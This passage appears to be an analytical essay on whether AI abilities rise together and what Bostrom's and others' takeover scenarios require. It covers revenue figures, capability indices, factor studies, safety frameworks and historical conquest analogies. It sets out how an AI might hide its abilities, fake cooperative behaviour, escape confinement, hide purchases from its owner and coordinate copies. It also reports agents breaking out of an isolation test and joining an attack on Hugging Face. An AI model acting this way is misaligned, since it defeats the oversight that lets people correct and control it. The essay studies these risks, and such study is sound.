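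But a new firm can reorganize only its own work. Many of the new applications in the online marketplaces presumably came from individuals and small firms with few old procedures, yet total use still did not rise. Firms built around AI could therefore remove the delay inside the company and still face delays among customers and regulators. National statistics may now be starting to show gains. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers had not yet appeared in these statistics, then said in March 2026 that a large upward revision showed signs of them.

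### Revenue without a wait

The companies that sell AI have grown much faster than these studies of output suggest. Anthropic published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

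| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers according to how much they use its models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explains. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. The tool may still have been worth the money, since $856 is a small fraction of an engineer's monthly pay. But spending per pull request rose about 12-fold, and a pull request is not yet something the customer can sell.

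Users can also gain far more than they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it. If competition lowers prices, more of the value will go to users rather than the companies. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

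Much of the revenue also goes to the owners of computers. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This roughly fits Bostrom's argument about digital workers, which implies that in a competitive market the cost of running another copy rises towards what the copy earns.

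At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy. Bostrom's economic productivity superpower requires more productive capability than the rest of civilization combined, so even if Claude generated all of that revenue, it would fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

### Who decides how to spend it

In Bostrom's account, the AI itself must have the money, or at least direct it. Claude's earnings belong to Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that the company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. Claude has no vote, and no major legal system lets a program own property or sign a contract in its own name.

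Anthropic nevertheless turns money into intelligence. It sells Claude's work, spends the proceeds on computing power and uses some of that power to train better models. People decide at each step what to buy and what to train. Greater earning power in one model can therefore lead to a more capable successor without giving either model control over resources.

Agents do spend money when someone lets them. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was told to launch a business that would make its owner at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Claude considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about parks and water projects planned by local governments. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. If the business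 succeeded, Claude would have done nearly all the work, but the owner would keep the profits and could close the business at any time.

Because the owner can stop the spending, a budget differs from the wealth Bostrom has in mind. An AI with a company credit card can buy computing power for purposes its owner would reject, but only until the owner sees the charges. To keep the money, it would have to hide the purchases, find a person willing to hold the account, or move the funds somewhere the owner could not reach. Those tasks require skill at hacking, persuasion and planning, which an AI doesn't gain just by being good at paid work.

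An AI could also gain practical control without taking anything, if the people in charge stopped examining its proposals. At the company in He and colleagues' study, nearly a third of pull requests went without any human review by April 2026, and people approved about half without writing a comment. The company could reverse those code changes. If managers approved an AI's budgets in the same way, they would still have the legal right to refuse them but would seldom know when they should.

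## Whether the abilities rise together

The tests of the six superpowers used different models at different times, so they can't show whether a model that is good at one ability is usually good at the others. Finding that out requires results from many models on many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 tests in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, is the best case so far for treating AI ability as a single quantity.

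### One number for each model

The index assumes that each model has a capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a test is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on an easier one. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch AI can compare two models that have no test in common. It set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

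A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs about 35 more capability points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-5's score in August 2025 to 168 by mid-November 2026. The best score among 240 models was 173 by then, according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5*, which compares that model with others. Single scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, a range equal to almost half a year of progress.

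The formula fits very well. It would fit badly if the tests measured unrelated abilities, since no single value of C could match both an excellent score in mathematics and a poor one in programming. Epoch AI also compared how models ranked on 15 of the tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The correlation was almost as high between tests from different fields (0.68) as between tests from the same field (0.79). But some pairs may have as few as five models in common, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

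Tests of professional work show a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5 led all eight indices that the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026, in fields including law, medicine and finance. Below the leading models, the rankings varied considerably by field, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

### What a general factor is

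Researchers often summarize such correlations with a general factor, as psychologists do for human test scores. Suppose many models take four tests, and their scores have these invented correlations:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Reading | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Programming | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Reading | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Bargaining | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1 |

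One hidden quantity, or factor, could produce all the correlations in the table. Its correlation with each test is called a loading. If the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming, 0.7 for reading and 0.2 for bargaining, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for mathematics and programming. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics but only 4% for bargaining.

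On average, the factor accounts for 50% of the differences in scores on the four tests. Without the bargaining test, it would account for 65%, so any such percentage depends partly on which tests are chosen.

### Factor studies of language models

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more parameters scored higher on both, though the gains diminished with size.

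*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the strongest result for a single factor. It analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores, compared with about half in typical studies of people. Every test had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the differences on each one. The researchers call this strong evidence of a general capability, but also a limitation of current testing, because many popular tests apparently measure the same thing.

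The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the studies conflict because they do not meet the conditions for this kind of analysis. One condition is a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

### Looking for a second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that a single number doesn't capture. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination uncorrelated with the first that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first combination accounted for about half of the variation, and all the weights listed for it were positive.

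The second combination was much smaller, and random data could almost have produced it. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this as a description of Anthropic's models, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. The remaining combinations looked like noise. But many scores were missing, and the analyst filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have hidden some real differences.

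Claude's weakness in mathematics didn't last. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, while earlier versions fell further short. Opus 4.5 had solved less than 10% of the problems on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 88%, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The second dimension therefore probably reflected what Anthropic was working on at the time.

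### Uneven profiles

Models with nearly the same general score can have very different strengths. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a general score of 152 and GPT-5 Pro 151. But GPT-5 Pro solved 48% of a set of chess puzzles, while Opus 4.5 solved 14%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 Pro solved 20% and Opus 4.5 solved 5%.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with people one ability at a time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a theory based on a century of factor studies of human tests, and score each out of 10.

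GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, including 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, 4 for mathematics, 2 for working memory and 0 for reasoning about new problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 a total of 58 and reproduces some of its individual scores.

| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and storing new long-term memories | 60 | 20 | 41 |
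| Retrieving memories | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The total more than doubled, but the scores for speed and for retrieving memories did not change. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues against adding up the scores, because a high score for one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. This matters for jobs that require several abilities at once. For example, an assistant that forgets each day's work by the next morning can't manage a long project, even if it knows a lot of mathematics.

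Gaps like these are compatible with a general factor, which depends on whether models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every line of the table. A profile shows how far each ability is from the human level. Every ability could improve with each new model while one remained far below that of an ordinary adult.

Models from 2026 still have weaknesses, though not always the same ones. In July, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's general index but was still weak on factual accuracy. On a test of knowledge, its rate of hallucination, or stating false things as fact, rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed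 robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Their scores on a demanding programming test were much closer, at 69.9% and 65.5%, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports.

### Correlation from shared training

Epoch AI warns that scores on tests whose results span many years will tend to correlate, because newer models have usually had more computation, more data and better training methods. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to sixteen because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among children born in the same month. One set of results in Epoch AI's comparison runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

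The range of models compared can greatly change the correlation between two abilities. Suppose both abilities improve with each generation of models but are otherwise unrelated. If the standard deviation between generations is three times that within a generation, the abilities correlate at 0.9. If researchers compare only recent models, so that the standard deviation between generations is a third of that within them, the same two abilities correlate at 0.1.

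Developers' choices could also produce the correlation. Epoch AI's analyst describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of the work. Test scores would look much the same in either world.

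Past AI systems include examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialized programs at many language tasks. The analyst thinks that the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, and that developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence.

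Fable 5.2's skill with robots may be evidence for the deep world. Anthropic says the model improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo it scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But without the training records, outsiders can't tell how much related material was in its training data.

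The two worlds have different consequences for Bostrom's argument. In the deep world, an AI that improved its underlying ability would get better at persuasion, planning and hacking without working on each separately. In the contingent world, it would have to obtain data and training for each, as researchers have had to do for persuasion.

### Different rates of growth

Correlated abilities can also grow at very different rates. Suppose one ability doubles every four months and another every two years, and every new model is better at both. Models would rank in the same order on both abilities, but after two years the first would have grown 64-fold and the second would have doubled.

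The index can fit just as well when abilities grow at different speeds, because each test has its own slope. If one kind of skill grows twice as fast as another, its tests get slopes twice as steep, and one number still predicts all the scores. So a good fit shows that the abilities move together, but not that they move at the same speed.

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and hacking. These can show a sudden jump or a particular model's strength, but not which field is improving faster in the long run. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Comparing hacking with programming in AISI's and METR's data is more useful for this, because both organisations measure tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them.

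### What the tests leave out

A general factor can only combine abilities researchers have tested. The general index includes almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 tests to produce the hacking version. Every test must have a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out contests that rank models by Elo ratings. A negotiation or a war game has no fixed percentage of correct answers, because the result depends on the opponent.

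The few results from such contests don't always follow the index. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 won more games than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, although its index score of 142 is about ten points lower than theirs. With so few games, luck could explain this. Among commercial models, persuasiveness was not reliably related to size. Studies of human groups disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' individual ability.

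These results can't show that bargaining, persuasion and teamwork are independent of the general factor. Persuasiveness increases with computation when the conversational training is the same, so its loading on the general factor is probably above zero. But nobody has measured whether that loading is closer to 0.9 or to 0.2. In the invented example, the general factor would account for 81% of the variation in results at a loading of 0.9, but only 4% at 0.2.

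### A number that forecasts well

A defender of the single quantity could accept all these objections and still use the index. A child's age predicts vocabulary, height and running speed quite well, even though age isn't an ability and explains little about how children learn to speak. Similarly, if more computation and better training improve most abilities, a number that tracks them will predict most abilities too. The forecast works in both the deep and the contingent world, as long as developers keep working on all the abilities.

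The index has passed one such test. Epoch AI launched it without METR's tasks among its inputs, but a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 4.3 months, close to the doubling time that AISI calculates from METR's data for an 80% success rate.

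Combining many tests seems to improve predictions of other abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used test scores to predict METR's time horizons. A typical single test explained 62% of the variation, and the combined score explained more. Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates the increase at 90% for the index and 40% for METR's horizon, so the index is a rough guide to the size of a change. METR's tasks are mostly programming, which the index already covers well, so predicting the results of negotiations or donation appeals would be a harder test.

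The number also predicts less well when someone changes its causes. Vocabulary and height are correlated across a school, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Bostrom's growth equation describes this kind of change, since the AI works directly on its own abilities and may raise some without the others. In the contingent world, Epoch AI's analyst expects general progress to continue only while growth and investment allow companies to pay for improvement in every area. An AI working alone with limited resources would have to choose which abilities to improve.

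### Data that would separate the views

The analyst suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favor the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make low correlations look more common than they are.

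Comparing models of the same generation would show how much of the correlation comes from general progress. Researchers could give the same tests, including persuasion, negotiation and work in groups, to 50 models released within a few months of one another. A measured correlation of 0.73 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.84, which is narrow enough to be informative. The influence of computation would be hard to remove completely, because companies seldom publish how much they used.

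To compare how fast the abilities grow, researchers would have to repeat the tests every few months and measure all the results against human performance. The hours an expert would need for the same work are a suitable measure for hacking and programming but not for persuasion, where a better measure might be the share of experienced human persuaders that a model outperforms. If the abilities reached the same human percentile at about the same time, a single number would describe them well.

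Training experiments would give the most direct evidence. A developer could make several copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training in a different field, such as mathematics, hacking or persuasion. It would leave one copy without extra training, then test every copy in every field. If the link between the abilities is deep, the copy trained in mathematics would also become noticeably more persuasive. If the link is contingent, that copy would improve at little besides mathematics. The companies that build the leading models have the computing power and records to run this experiment, and they probably already know part of the answer from training their own models.

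## What takeover arguments need from each ability

Arguments that an AI could take over the world differ in how many abilities they require and how strong each must be. Evidence that the abilities improve together therefore strengthens some of these arguments a lot and hardly affects others. Bostrom's scenario in chapter 6 mentions all six superpowers but doesn't need them all.

### Bostrom's four phases

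On page 95, Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent machine wants to seize power in a world where it has no peers yet. He leaves its reasons to chapter 7. In his scenario, scientists build a seed AI and at first do most of the work of improving it. Once the AI is better at AI design than its programmers, it improves itself in rapid cycles and gains all the superpowers. It then makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and escapes if its makers have confined it. When it is strong enough to stop hiding, it acts openly, perhaps by eliminating humanity with a weapon developed in secret.

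| Phase | Superpower it uses | Possible substitute | Coordination it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists build a seed AI | None | None needed | Ordinary human teamwork |
| The AI improves itself | Intelligence amplification | Strategizing, if the AI gets people to improve it | Each new version keeps the same goal |
| The AI prepares in secret | Strategizing for the plan, hacking or social manipulation for the escape | Hacking, persuasion and money can often replace one another | Every copy keeps the secret |
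| The AI acts openly | Technology research | Taking over existing weapons, governments or markets | Machines around the world act together |

The AI has to get through every phase, but it can often choose how. To affect the physical world, it can take control of robots and automated laboratories, recruit people or pay for services. Bostrom puts economic productivity in brackets in his diagram of the phases, presumably because the AI could manage without it. He offers no substitute for strategizing in the third phase, since the other abilities all serve the plan.

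Bostrom does not list the assumptions in the last column, but his scenario depends on them. After escaping, the AI spreads over the Internet to gain hardware, and it may then consist of many copies on many machines. A single copy could ruin the plan by warning people or trying to make its own deal with them.

Bostrom builds the same assumption into a definition on page 100. A "wise singleton" is a power that is internally coordinated, has no outside opponents, and is patient and careful about threats to its existence. He asks how capable it would have to be to eventually colonize much of the universe. In *Superintelligence 8*, Grace describes this threshold as low, because human intelligence is already enough. If that is right, humanity falls short because it is divided and impatient, and a more intelligent AI with the same faults would too.

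A more specific version of the takeover needs fewer superpowers. In Box 6 (p. 98), Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories and gets someone to combine what arrives. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom notes that only the first and last steps require a superpower, technology research. Finding a gullible person on the Internet takes ordinary human skill, as does devising the plan, since a human thought of it. An AI that started without Internet access would also need hacking or social manipulation, or intelligence amplification to develop one of them.

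Bostrom warns against focusing on the details of a particular takeover plan. Any plan that people can imagine sets only a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, because the superintelligence would probably think of a better one. That argument is reasonable for a system that outperforms people at everything. For a system with uneven abilities, the outcome depends on whether there is a plan that avoids its weaknesses, and we can't determine whether one exists from a general claim about superintelligence.

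### All five abilities, or any one

To see how much these differences matter, suppose that each of Bostrom's six abilities, except the one in brackets, has a 30% chance of reaching the level a takeover needs. If the five abilities are independent, the chance of a sufficient set is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, when the AI must have all five, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, when any one is enough. If the five always rise and fall together, the chance is 30% in both cases. The middle column assumes a 50% chance that the abilities are independent and a 50% chance that they move together.

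| What the AI must have | Independent | Even chance of either | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.24% | 15% | 30% |
| Amplification, strategizing, technology research, and either hacking or social manipulation | 1.4% | 16% | 30% |
| Technology research, and either hacking or social manipulation | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| Any one | 83% | 57% | 30% |

The second row roughly follows the four phases, and the third follows Box 6 for an AI without Internet access. If an AI has a 30% chance of gaining each of five independent abilities, treating them as a single quantity puts the risk at 30%. That overstates the risk more than a hundredfold if the AI needs all five, and understates it if the AI needs only one, since the risk is then 83%.

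The figures also change if the AI can use one ability to develop others. Suppose it needs all five independent abilities, but having intelligence amplification would give it a 50% chance of being able to develop the other four. Its chance of having all five then rises from 0.24% to 15%. All these numbers are invented, and they cover only whether the AI has the abilities, not whether it would want power or whether anyone would stop it.

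Kaj Sotala has argued for taking the last row seriously. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argues that it may be unwise to consider only an AI that can dominate the world completely. In an earlier summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he considers an AI with only the abilities a takeover requires. He calls these "crucial capabilities" and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala argues that an AI needs to be superintelligent only in the dimensions that matter for the danger. This is his reply to people who sometimes dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

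The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that one ability is enough for a takeover. Sotala's case is strongest for a lower bar, which he calls a major strategic advantage. An AI has this if it could cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more. Such an AI might still be unable to rule anyone afterward, or even to survive. Skill at biological warfare alone could plausibly meet this bar, though the skill required depends on the world's defenses. The 83% figure is therefore more relevant to catastrophe than to the kind of takeover Bostrom describes.

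Sotala also explains why an AI might act before it was likely to win. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 20% chance in a year, but a rival AI has a 90% chance of acting first and shutting it out. Waiting leaves it with a 2% chance, so it does better to try now. Several weak systems that reasoned this way could do enormous damage in failed attempts.

An AI also does not always need to escape. Sotala lists reasons why people might release it themselves, including commercial pressure, criminal motives, ethical conviction, desperation and confidence that it is safe. It could even be in control while formally confined. If it advised a corporation and had never been wrong, employees might not risk their jobs by ignoring its advice. Because human decisions can take the place of hacking and social manipulation, an AI's lack of those abilities is less reassuring.

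### Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes an argument that needs no superpower. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer can do. Using estimates from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to train it. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

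Karnofsky's argument relies on many copies of a model instead of exceptional ability, but it still requires a wide range of abilities. A remote worker can plan, persuade, program and remember last week's decisions. If the model is poor at one of these, all its copies are poor at it, and the group would have to work around the weakness. The number of copies is also uncertain. If doing a person's job took ten times as much computation as Cotra estimated, there would be a tenth as many workers.

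Karnofsky treats coordination as a premise. He asks the reader to assume that AI systems, "for some weird reason," work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later posts. He uses the same premise to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would each have AI and so keep one another in check. If all the systems share an aim that conflicts with ours, he argues, it doesn't matter who owns them, and we should compare the total numbers and resources of AIs and people.

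The comparison looks very different without that premise. Suppose there are 300 million copies and one in a hundred joins the plot. Three million skilled workers would still be a formidable organization, but the copies' owners could have the other 297 million look for them. Such a lopsided split may be unlikely among copies of one model, since whatever leads one to join could lead the rest to join too. For example, most of the OpenAI agents that used the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they also faced a common obstacle.

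People could also switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or use a company's own machines while faking the signs of normal work. This scenario therefore requires persuasion, hacking and secrecy at human level, against owners with strong reasons to look closely. Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would be enough to stop the AIs, because people in civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

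### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo questions whether a conqueror needs a large army either. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he describes three small European forces of the early 16th century that defeated much larger opponents.

| Commander | His own soldiers | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 when he landed in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The capital, Tenochtitlán, fell in 1521 |
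| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The larger Inca empire, during a civil war and an epidemic | Spain dominated the whole region by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | States around the Indian Ocean | Portugal held strategic ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo doesn't think the commanders' individual talent explains this, because one small region would be unlikely to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. Better weapons helped, but in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have conquered Mexico. He credits the rest to skill in strategizing and social manipulation, including diplomacy, that the conquerors had acquired from their predecessors' experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for more than a century, and Pizarro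 presumably learned from Cortés. He concludes that, in fairly favorable circumstances, an AI might take over with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'.

A reader objected that diseases from Europe and Africa were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in Mexico and Peru, while Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people already had immunity, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. He points out that Afonso's victories involved no epidemic. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had, so if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of Aztec strength, he would still have faced odds of a hundred to one. But an epidemic that kills commanders and officials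 can weaken a society by more than the share of people it kills, because the survivors can no longer act together.

Historians have a more basic objection, which is that a few Spaniards did not conquer the Aztecs on their own. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Peoples such as the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards for their own political goals. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. One of those books treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. According to the publisher's summary of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the native peoples saw a civil war in which the Spaniards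 played an important but secondary part.

Alliances also matter in Afonso's case. *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to deference to powerful states outside Europe. Afonso wanted ports and did not try to conquer whole empires. Historians disagree more about disease than about alliances. The books in Dyck's review play down both disease and technology. The New York Journal of Books review of political scientist J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* attributes the American conquests to both alliances and disease.

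Kokotajlo mentions the allies and says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, but the historians' account changes what his examples show. If the Spaniards were one party in a war among many, they won by joining a large coalition and coming to dominate it, partly by breaking their treaties with their allies afterwards, rather than by overcoming odds of a thousand to one. An AI in a similar position would need opponents who were already divided, allies with their own reasons to fight, and a way to end up ahead of those allies. It would not need to be more capable than the rest of civilization combined. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

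The conquests Kokotajlo cites involved less coordination than Karnofsky's argument requires. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought one another in a civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could also win while competing fiercely. But the conquistadors could agree that Spain should rule, and it's unclear what shared aim AI systems with different owners and goals would have.

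### Whether people can withhold power

All these arguments rely on inferring what an AI will control from what it can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to that inference by distinguishing capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as prehistoric people but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so a more capable AI can add to human power instead of replacing it.

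Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can stop AI from becoming more capable, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and limiting a system's access to what its job requires. They expect companies to do much of this without being required to, because a product that its owner can't control is a bad product. They also argue that an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into products and spreading its use. He sees a big gap between models and products, which gives people time to decide what to allow.

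Bostrom's third phase contains a reply to the point about minor tasks. An AI planning a takeover would pretend to be cooperative while it was weak, so a good record would not distinguish it from a trustworthy one. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on their other controls to tell the two apart. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would not limit an AI that could act through the Internet.

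Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that people will not withhold power from AI, because companies already connect their systems to the Internet and profit from giving them more to do. They also think a superintelligence could turn a small foothold into a large one by paying, persuading or deceiving people. They admit that they can't say how it would win, and compare this to chess, where an amateur can be sure of losing to the best program without being able to predict its moves.

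The chess comparison works only when both sides start with the same pieces. The program is less certain to win if it plays without its queen, and withholding power from an AI is like removing its pieces. A strong enough player can overcome a large handicap, so the disagreement is partly about how much better than people an AI would be. Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right about a true superintelligence. Their case is weaker for a system that is superhuman at hacking but ordinary at planning, because its owners would have more chances to notice and correct their own mistakes.

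Recent events support each side on one point. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that was supposed to isolate them, and the software company that He and colleagues studied let AI-assisted code through with less and less human review. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people can withhold power, but they were too confident if they expected companies to do it reliably. But AISI's agent failed to get its code past a maintainer who refused it, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

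### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI developers already treat dangerous abilities separately in their safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each had its own High and Critical levels, so OpenAI could later rate GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking without making the same claim about biology. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research. A developer might use a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to decide when to start testing, but can't use it to decide which protections to add.

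OpenAI's three categories correspond roughly to hacking, intelligence amplification and one dangerous part of technology research. Neither strategizing nor economic productivity had its own category. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, which is close to strategizing, as a subject for further research.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked social manipulation under the category of persuasion. It reserved the Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. The 2025 version dropped the category. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It chose to address persuasion by prohibiting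 the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for influence operations.

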